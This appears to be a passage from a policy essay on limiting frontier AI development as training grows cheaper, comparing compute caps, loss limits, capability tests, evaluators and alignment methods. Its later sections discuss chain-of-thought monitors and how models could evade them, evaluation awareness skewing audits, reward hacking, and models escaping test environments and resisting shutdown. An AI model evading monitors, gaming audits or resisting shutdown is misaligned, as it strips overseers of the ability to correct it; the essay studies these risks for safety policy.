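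Finding the main researchers looks manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work, and station auditors at organisations that used to do AI research. Scher later catalogued 28 mechanisms and expected whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. For known companies, software could review all new code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets.

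Large training runs would already be supervised, which provides another check on secret research. A secret team might invent a method on a few chips, but would then want a big cluster to get the full benefit. Inspectors who reviewed the code there could see that it used an unfamiliar method. This safeguard works well in the current paradigm, where many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, but it offers no protection against a method that never needs a big cluster.

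Small experiments are much harder to police. About half of the past innovations that Barnett examined in 2025 used less computing capacity than eight H100s, an amount that Scher calls effectively undetectable. The list of people to watch is also incomplete. An estimated 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more have some technical training. A low-compute paradigm may be discovered by a neuroscientist or a student who has never worked at a leading company, so monitoring those companies' staff could miss them.

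Scher expects many people to stop because the work is illegal and investors have left, and informally guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a tenth of the effort would produce threefold gains each decade instead of each year, and the cap would last 57 years instead of 5.7. Progress would probably fall less than that, because researchers now duplicate a lot of each other's work and those who remained could concentrate on the best ideas. If they still managed a third of the present rate, the cap would last about 17 years. Nobody has tested Scher's guess about how far research effort would fall.

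Banning some research would seriously restrict science. Countries in the agreement could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish forbidden research, and officials could revise what was forbidden as the field changed. They would often have to judge a project before anyone knew where it would lead. For example, one official might class the Tiny Recursive Model as a harmless application, while another might class it as a step toward general AI that needs very little compute. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

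American law offers some precedent for restricting private research. Information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. Courts have not settled whether that rule violates freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it. Until 1996 the United States also used its arms-export rules to restrict private work on cryptography. But nuclear research needs rare materials, which makes it easier to control than work that people can do on a rented computer.

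Scher and colleagues call the restrictions regrettable but argue that the alternative is worse, because if methods kept improving, governments would have to monitor consumer computers to maintain the same protection. The argument is strong for anyone who already accepts that the halt must last for decades. Someone who wants a delay of two or three years could reasonably keep the cap without restricting research, because efficiency gains alone probably wouldn't make the cap ineffective in that time.

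A secret AI project currently needs both chips and people with rare skills, who may reveal it. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research, it will need only the chips. Anyone can copy such a system, and a small one might run on consumer hardware. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, and a company that already scans users' requests for attempts to make weapons could also scan for AI research. But scanning works only on chips that inspectors know about.

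Scher suggests preventing such systems from being built, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data. It may be too late for that, since companies were already automating parts of their research by mid-2026. The draft agreement lets people keep running existing models because those of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much. Each stronger generation of models weakens that justification, so a cap agreed later would need more intrusive controls on inference from the start.

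### Moving compute away from capability research

A company can also slow down without waiting for a treaty. Dean and Larsen propose that each AI company keep a record of every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and what code it used. Software and staff would sort the jobs by purpose. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Capability research would include anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also helped safety, as well as running AI systems that assist with such research. The plan therefore covers a use of compute that caps on training miss.

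Once outsiders could trust the figures, companies would limit the share of compute used for capability research and give the rest to customers and safety work. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. By an intelligence explosion, they mean a rapid acceleration of progress once AI systems do most AI research. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

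A simple calculation suggests that the figure is plausible. In their example, capability research takes 66% of a company's compute, so a 15% limit cuts it by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, the smaller share equals the old amount after

ln 4.4 / ln 4 ≈ 1.07 years

If compute determines the pace of research, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the company then stays about thirteen months behind where it would have been.

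The delay could be much shorter if discovery needs little compute. Under the limit, a company with a million H100-equivalents would keep 150,000 for capability research, enough to run almost 19,000 eight-chip experiments at once. It would run out of good ideas long before it ran out of chips. The limit would still slow large experiments and the training of new models, so it would have some effect as long as new methods had to be tested at scale. But it would hardly slow the discovery of a low-compute paradigm, and it wouldn't apply to a small group outside the participating companies.

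Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. The same calculation would then give a delay of about ten months. The six unreported points would matter far more if an experiment that used little compute could produce a breakthrough.

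An earlier plan would restrict capability research more tightly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest giving at least 70% of compute to customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that they couldn't easily hide capability work in it. This cleverly avoids arguments over what counts as safety research. However, if a safety project found a much cheaper way to train models, publication would give it to everyone, so the exceptions would need to cover such discoveries.

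The compute for safety research could come from serving customers rather than from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds, in an economic model, that making this shift early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Cutting capability research as well lowers these probabilities by at most one more percentage point. The result depends on the model's assumed relationship between compute and safety knowledge, which nobody has measured. If the result is roughly right, companies could get most of the benefit without slowing capability research, and a sudden fall in the compute needed for new capabilities would make early safety work more urgent.

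### The value of delay under each kind of shift

If efficiency improves steadily, a cap on training probably lasts for a few years, and longer if research restrictions work even moderately well. Its value depends on how people use that time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, while the American lead over China is much shorter. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. On this view, even a short delay is valuable if it leads to an agreement, but would achieve much less if the companies resumed afterwards.

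A cap that collapses could also cause a sudden jump in capabilities. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year for five years while training large models is banned. When the cap ends, the same chips will accomplish 243 times as much, and companies could use all of that improvement in their next training run. Restricting research would make the jump smaller and the cap last longer. Without such restrictions, governments would need to relax a cap in stages.

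Rules about chips hold up better than rules about training runs when companies reallocate compute. The same chips can run pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, so export controls and Dean and Larsen's limit still apply however a company divides its compute among them. A cap on training doesn't limit how long a finished model may reason, and it would also require supervising small clusters, which are the hardest to find.

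If advanced AI can be developed with little compute, chip controls and caps on training both fail. Scher and colleagues say their agreement "would not be robust" to the success of low-compute methods. Its research restrictions would be the only part left, and they are weakest against small groups with ordinary hardware.

That is still a poor reason to reject a cap. Based on a count of past changes of approach, the chance that a change lowering frontier compute would arrive within ten years is roughly 6% to 19%, or about 4% to 11% over 5.7 years at a constant rate. Efficiency gains are therefore much more likely than such a change to end a cap, and until then the cap would delay the systems that large developers are building. Governments could use those years to build defences that work whatever method an attacker's AI uses.

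## Limits based on capability, company or research activity instead of compute

Compute thresholds and training caps stop working when a dangerous system needs less compute than the limit allows. Governments and AI companies could instead set limits on what a model can do, on how much AI research AI systems do, or on the companies that build models. None of these limits becomes outdated merely because training takes less compute. But someone still has to find the system and measure it, and most current measurements are designed for language models.

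### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI companies agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. The companies would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

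Pachocki reports loss as log-perplexity:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent on average to a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Loss has a clear advantage over a FLOP count because better methods lower it even when compute stays the same, so steady efficiency gains don't make a limit on loss obsolete. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate, lists Pachocki's other reasons for using loss: it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't max out as benchmarks do, and may be an early sign of abilities that nobody has tested yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

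Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not predict which ones. OpenAI may reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November. At the newer rate, the company would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the older rate, it would take about 1.5 and 2.4 years.

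It is less clear that capability has accelerated as much. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the acceleration in loss is roughly 4 to 10 times, and the capability index shows no comparable acceleration. OpenAI also tested on a fairly small set of data from its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

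Equal falls in loss may not be equally important, because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Going from 0.75 to 0.70 would remove a third of the remaining avoidable error if that floor were 0.60, but only a ninth if it were 0.30.

Lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two options each. One gives the right option a probability of 60% every time, so it gets all ten right with a loss of 0.51. The other gives the right option 90% on nine questions and 10% on the last, so it gets one wrong but has a lower loss of 0.33.

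Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models assign a passage the same total log-probability of −9, but one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their losses are 0.9 and 0.6, though they predict the passage equally well. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a reasonable third party could assemble a suitable dataset fairly easily.

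### Kaplan's reply

In December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit. The most obvious is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these figures, in which the capability index is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
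|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable by 12 points. Anthropic's models show the same problem. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Reallocating compute has therefore already made loss a weaker measure of capability. Pachocki had acknowledged that loss leaves out later stages of training, and the phrase "and other measurements" allows for a remedy. The two scientists therefore differ mainly on how heavily to rely on loss.

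Kaplan also objects that a developer can easily make loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing the final phase of training or adding a second training objective. Customers pay for capability rather than low pretraining loss, so a developer that wanted a worse score on a capability index would have to sell a worse model or lie about its capability.

Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme version of the trick, in which a company trains a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. An auditor would spot that immediately, but subtler changes might have an innocent explanation, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens.

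The last objection is that a limit on loss would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models. Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous, partly because Anthropic's larger models scored better in an audit for misaligned behaviour. The limit might also fail to slow progress enough, because Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

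They still support the proposal because it would slow development somewhat and companies could tighten it later. But they would also restrict research into better pretraining methods, because unused improvements would otherwise pile up, as under a training cap, and someone could steal them.

All of this assumes that the system is a pretrained text predictor, because a model has a log-perplexity only if it assigns probabilities to text. LeCun's world models predict embeddings, the Tiny Recursive Model revises a grid of colours, and Byrnes's hypothetical brain-like agent would choose actions. One could attach a text predictor to any of them, but the loss would mostly measure that predictor. A company that switched to such a method could avoid the limit without cheating, since it would have no log-perplexity to report. If the low-compute method still involved pretraining a text predictor, the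 limit could apply to it just as it could to current models.

### Capability tests

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model, including a capability index. Such an index relies on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary, explains that this puts models and benchmarks on one scale and allows an estimate for a model that has taken only some of the tests.

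On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a = 0.1, GPT-4.5, at 137, should score about 43%, and o3, at 149, about 71%. Models at 180 and 190 should score 98% and 99%, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish them. Someone has to keep writing harder tests as models improve. An index also averages over many skills, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but mediocre at everything else could have an unremarkable score.

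Developers' own safety rules therefore rely more on tests of specific dangers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. To test for this, developers can have novices simulate key steps in an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

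The result of any such test depends on how much inference compute the tester allows. The UK's AI Security Institute ran leading models with different token budgets. Its paper *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens. Extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. It made little difference on a set of health questions.

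AISI also estimated the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this from about 2 hours to 14. A safety rule that applied once a model could do eight-hour tasks would therefore cover the same model only if it were tested with the larger budget. Newer models also gain more from large budgets, so the trend over the past year looks about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. A tester who never changed the budget would increasingly underestimate new models.

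Capability tests can still work when developers reallocate compute, if testers use enough compute and report scores across the whole range instead of a single score. This gets expensive for long tasks. AISI estimates that a model needs millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one.

A different kind of system would be harder to test. Most benchmarks give a model a written question or a set of computer tools and score its output. The Tiny Recursive Model can't process written questions, so most of the benchmarks behind the index couldn't test it. ARC-AGI could, because it specifies a task (turning one grid into another) without prescribing a method. Trials with novices would also still work because they measure what a person achieves with a system's help.

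Tests could also mislead if an agent kept learning after release, as Sutton wants, because it might fail a test in its first week and pass it in its tenth. Experts have spent years finding the instructions and tools that bring out a language model's best performance. With an unfamiliar system they would start from nothing, and a low score might only mean that they had used it badly.

### How much AI research AI does

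Some researchers would watch for when AI starts to speed up its own development. METR already tests for the relevant skills. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these skills are getting harder to measure. Models still do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful.

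Tests of skill don't measure how much a company's research has sped up. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 trying to measure this by studying internal performance data, training compute and staffing, and by interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the change to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

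The estimate is too uncertain to base a legal limit on. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If a law forbade companies to double their pace, a regulator could not tell from this estimate whether Anthropic had broken it. Companies can also speed up by hiring more people, so the regulator would have to establish the cause as well as the pace.

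Simpler measures, such as code output and staff surveys, have their own problems. By mid-2026 Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that each researcher therefore got more than twice as much done, assuming the code was as good as before, but some colleagues disagree. The gain depends largely on how important code is to research. In a simple model where code and all other work count equally and the other work stays constant, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If code counts for only a tenth, the gain is 23%. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

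Outsiders can do this work only if the company gives them access. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's and could test unreleased models. This matters because the strongest models are often unreleased. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. Kaplan also supports a waiting period before a company uses a new internal model for capability research, which would give evaluators time to test it.

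METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of why research is going so well would be useful to competitors, but it leaves readers to take much of the conclusion on trust. A government inspector with a duty of secrecy could see the evidence without publishing it.

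Independent evaluators can also disagree with a company about whether its models have crossed a threshold the company set. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A state that wanted to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would first have to define it. That is difficult because a model contributes to AI research whether it finishes a programmer's line of code or designs and runs experiments by itself. The emergency shutdown power that California's November review recommended would avoid the need for an exact definition, but officials would need to know when to use it. Embedded evaluators could tell them if the law allowed it.

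Measures of automated research don't depend on how models are trained, so they still work if training becomes more efficient. They also work if companies shift compute from training to inference, because automated researchers run on inference. They could even provide warning of a low-compute paradigm. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If a company's own models found a method that needed far less compute, evaluators embedded there might be the first outsiders to hear of it, but they would learn nothing about a discovery made elsewhere.

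### Rules for companies

A regulator could avoid measuring individual models by imposing duties on every developer above a certain size. METR (2025) similarly planned to assess loss-of-control risk for each company as a whole. Many dangers aren't specific to a single model, such as weak security, unreleased systems and the way a company uses AI in its own research.

A company's size is also easy to check because auditors already inspect its accounts. A developer couldn't escape its duties by training a model just below a compute threshold or by moving compute from pretraining to inference. Most startups would stay exempt.

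Spending on AI research is probably a better test than revenue, because a well-funded laboratory may develop a powerful system before it has any customers. Regulators would have to count affiliated companies together, decide which spending qualifies, and stop large companies from labeling AI research as something else, though tax authorities regularly deal with similar disputes.

Limits based on company spending can miss a small newcomer with a much better method. Suppose a company employs twenty researchers at $1 million each per year and rents a thousand H100 chips at $2 an hour. The chips cost about $17.5 million a year, so the total is less than $40 million. A rule that applied only above $100 million of annual spending would not cover this company. If its method needed no more compute than the central estimate of what a human brain uses in its first thirty years, those chips could finish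 training in eleven days.

Lowering the limit to $10 million would cover this company, but it would also cover many harmless ones and still exempt a discovery made at a university or on a few graphics cards. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards. The next approach may come from a large company, as the transformer did, but a rule based on company size would fail in Byrnes's "brain in a box in a basement" scenario.

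### Reporting, liability and preparation

Some measures, such as a duty to report incidents, can work without anyone judging in advance which systems are dangerous. The duty could apply to any developer or user, whatever the system's design. Reports would have been useful in 2026, when models repeatedly escaped from their testing environments without causing a catastrophe. But reports come only after an incident, and people outside the industry may not recognise an incident when they see one.

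Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to be careful even before there are rules for their technology. It works best against companies with large assets, since a company with $20 million that causes $10 billion of damage can pay only 0.2% of it. Compulsory insurance would help, since insurers would want to inspect what they cover, but a secret project wouldn't buy any. Courts would also need to trace the harm to a particular system.

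Society can also prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread. Bernardi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems exist gets less practical as the number of developers grows. They recommend reducing the harm done when a given capability reaches a given number of people. Society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them, or remedy the damage afterwards. For cyberattacks, this could mean making attack tools harder to get, fixing software flaws, and keeping backups.

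Once a flaw is fixed, attackers can't exploit it whatever kind of AI they use, so this approach is the least affected by a change of paradigm. But defenders need time to make the fixes. If capabilities spread through steady efficiency gains, defenders may have a few years between the first dangerous model and its imitators. If the first dangerous system is already cheap, they may have to prepare before they have seen what it can do.

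None of these measures would reliably stop a system that escaped human control. Reporting helps only if people can still intervene when the report arrives. Liability requires a defendant, and no payment could make up for a catastrophe that killed most people or permanently took away their power to decide anything. Hardened computers and DNA screening would slow such a system down, and might be enough to stop a weak one. But defences against misuse are usually designed for attackers who get tired, make mistakes and fear punishment. A capable system could keep looking for a flaw that nobody had fixed, and the AI that defenders relied on might include copies of that system.

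Bernardi and colleagues consider people gradually losing control to AI decision-makers. Institutions can respond by choosing which decisions to hand over, but they lose that choice once a system acts against their wishes and resists shutdown. Preventing such behavior requires action before or during development, and that again depends on knowing who is building what.

### How the alternatives compare

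| Approach | Who measures or enforces | Steady efficiency gains | Reallocated compute | Low-compute paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Developers, ideally with auditors | Works | Misses most of the gain | Fails unless the new method also pretrains a text predictor |
| Capability tests | Developers, AISI, METR | Work, but more developers need testing | Work with large inference budgets | Work only for known systems and tests that leave the method open |
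| Automated research | Embedded evaluators | Works | Works | Works only inside companies that admit evaluators |
| Company size | Regulators, from accounts | Works until small companies catch up | Works | Fails against a small newcomer |
| Incident reporting | Developers and users | Works after the event | Works after the event | Works after the event, if somebody recognises the cause |
| Liability | Courts | Works against companies that can pay | Works against companies that can pay | Weak against small or secret projects |
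| Preparing society | Governments and businesses | Works, with some years of warning | Works, with less warning | Works against some misuse, perhaps with no warning |

Regulators can cover many of the gaps under the first two kinds of shift by combining approaches. For instance, they could require companies above a certain size to admit evaluators, who could then run capability tests with large budgets. Combining approaches adds much less protection in a low-compute paradigm, because all three would fail if nobody knew about the developer.

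## Which alignment methods would carry over

If nobody can find a dangerous system's developer in time, safety depends on whether that developer knows how to make the system behave safely. Alignment methods don't rely on measuring compute, and a small team can use many of them as well as a large company can. But most rely on features of today's language models. Some need a system that already has human concepts, for example, and others need one that reasons in words. A new kind of system might keep some of these features and lose others.

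### Training on preferences and written principles

Developers turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant by post-training it. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods: fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

Preference training starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would choose, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well. In a common variant, another model does most of the comparing, using a list of written principles. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model's behaviour. With that penalty, the best result that training can reach is

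P_new(answer) ∝ P_old(answer) × e^(r/β)

Here r is the reward model's score for the answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a pretrained model gives a helpful answer 1% of the time and an unhelpful one otherwise, and r/β is 5 higher for the helpful answer. Training multiplies the odds of the helpful answer by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to 60%. If the helpful answer had started with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the same training would raise that probability only to about 10⁻⁴⁸. Preference training therefore mostly selects among things the model can already do. Written principles have the same limitation, since they work only on a model that already understands the words in them.

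Byrnes centres an argument in *Foom & Doom 2* on this dependence. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating people, and they pick up human habits and values in the process. Byrnes illustrates this with invented numbers. A model's chance of writing a hard mathematical proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after preference training, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Measured in powers of ten, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the total improvement.

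A brain-like learner would lack this support, because watching people do something wouldn't make it do the same. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but it would join the queue only if it already wanted some. Similarly, it could learn all the facts about human kindness without becoming kind. Its aims would come from its reward function, which programmers would have to write, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows what to write.

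Programmers could try a reward model trained on human preferences. Byrnes expects this to fail because the learner would need much stronger training than a language model does. When developers train a language model too hard against a reward model, it produces answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly, but these tend to be harmless nonsense, such as one word repeated many times. A system that was good at planning might instead produce effective plans that the reward model wrongly rated highly. A reward that depends only on observed behaviour would also be the same whether the system avoided harm or just avoided getting caught.

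Nobody can test this argument until such a system exists. Most people care about others, which gives some reason for hope because it shows that at least one reward function can produce compassion in a brain-like learner. Byrnes guesses that the genome encodes the relevant drives in the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and is trying to work out what those drives are. The argument is also weaker for approaches that keep some pretraining. Sutton's agents would learn from experience, but if they started as pretrained language models, preference training would still have human-like behaviour to select from.

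### Smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning

A milder version of Byrnes's argument applies to current models. Preference training removes rude or incoherent behaviour, but it can't distinguish a model that will keep behaving well from one that would stop when it got the chance, because both give the same answers. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards whatever succeeds, which can include cheating. The more of a model's ability comes from that stage, the less comes from imitating people. Shifting compute to reinforcement learning could therefore weaken preference training even without a change of paradigm.

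In December 2026, Anthropic released data from an automated audit for misaligned behaviour in four Claude models that were post-trained together. 机器之心 reports scores, where lower is better, of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan takes this as a sign that stronger pretrained models generalise better from alignment training, and that smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning would be riskier.

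Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for test awareness, so it may have done well partly because it recognised the audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own results, test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%.

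Test awareness would have to lower the misalignment score by about 1.7 points in each affected conversation to explain the whole gap of 0.12 between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. This rough calculation assumes that the score is an average over similar conversations. A 1.7-point drop would be large for scores that average less than 3, so awareness probably explains only part of the gap. But nobody outside Anthropic can be sure, because the company has published almost nothing about the effect's size or direction.

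The audit also compared different pretrained models, not different amounts of reinforcement learning. Kaplan bases the second half of the claim on Anthropic's experience. The company runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and heavy training in a badly designed one can amplify a model's tendency to chase the score. Some recently reported incidents involved faulty environments. A cleaner experiment would keep the pretrained model fixed and vary the reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for such work. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

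Good behaviour in current models is therefore limited evidence about later ones, even within the same paradigm. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about the future and explains why.

### Reading the chain of thought

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read those steps and flag anything suspicious. This catches a lot of misbehavior, because models that exploit a flaw in a test often write that they are going to, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

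*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that chain-of-thought monitoring works partly because of how transformers are built. While a transformer works on one token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write a token and read it back. A model with 100 layers can therefore do only about 100 dependent steps before it has to write a token, so any longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the text.

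Hard tasks therefore leave some trace in the text, but people may not be able to understand it. Models write their reasoning in ordinary language mainly because they learned to do so in pretraining. On easier tasks they don't need to write it out, and may do so only out of habit. Korbak and colleagues also point out that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks.

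Several changes could make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives the model no reason to keep its reasoning readable. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning directly, the model may learn to leave it out of the text. New architectures could also let models reason at any length in lists of numbers instead of words.

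Some of this decline had begun by 2026. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning somewhat less legible, and that models could complete more tasks without a chain of thought as their pretraining loss fell. Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked to. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models can improve too. A better monitor would help when the written reasoning is hard to follow, but not when the model leaves its reasoning out of the text.

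*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separately measures the legibility and coverage of a model's chain of thought. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Reallocating compute could affect both. Longer reasoning gives a monitor more to read, while heavier reinforcement learning may make the text harder to understand.

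Several of the proposed low-compute methods have no chain of thought to read. The Tiny Recursive Model stores its intermediate reasoning as numbers, and LeCun's world models would compare embeddings. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) acknowledges that a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) can rely on chain of thought only if leading AIs "keep looking like LLMs". Developers might train another model to translate unreadable reasoning into text, but people would then need some way to check the translation. This would be hardest for a system whose concepts had no close human equivalents.

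### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network to learn what it represents and how it produces its output. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three tools built for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, which are recurrent networks. A recurrent network compresses all earlier input into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token.

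One tool, steering, changes a model's behaviour by adding a list of numbers, v, to its internal activations:

v = mean(h | behaviour) − mean(h | opposite behaviour)

Here h stands for the activations at one layer while the model reads examples of each kind. In networks of about three billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in a transformer trained on the same text. It had little effect on flattery in either network. Paulo and colleagues could also steer both recurrent networks through their compressed state, which transformers don't have.

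Another tool, the tuned lens, reads out a network's provisional guess at the next word after each layer. It depends on a feature that all these networks share, in which each layer adds a correction to a running total:

h_next = h + F(h)

The guesses got better from layer to layer in the recurrent networks, as they do in transformers.

In the test most relevant to safety, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained Bob. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's activations, on easy questions with Alice. The best probes could pick out the right answers to hard questions with Bob, even though the network gave wrong ones. They scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is useful but far from reliable.

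Circuit analysis, which traces a computation through particular components, depends more on the architecture. Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared a transformer with a Mamba model and found that most of their internal features had close counterparts. The circuits that continue a repeated sequence were also similar in structure, but the two networks passed information between tokens differently, so researchers had to work out that part again.

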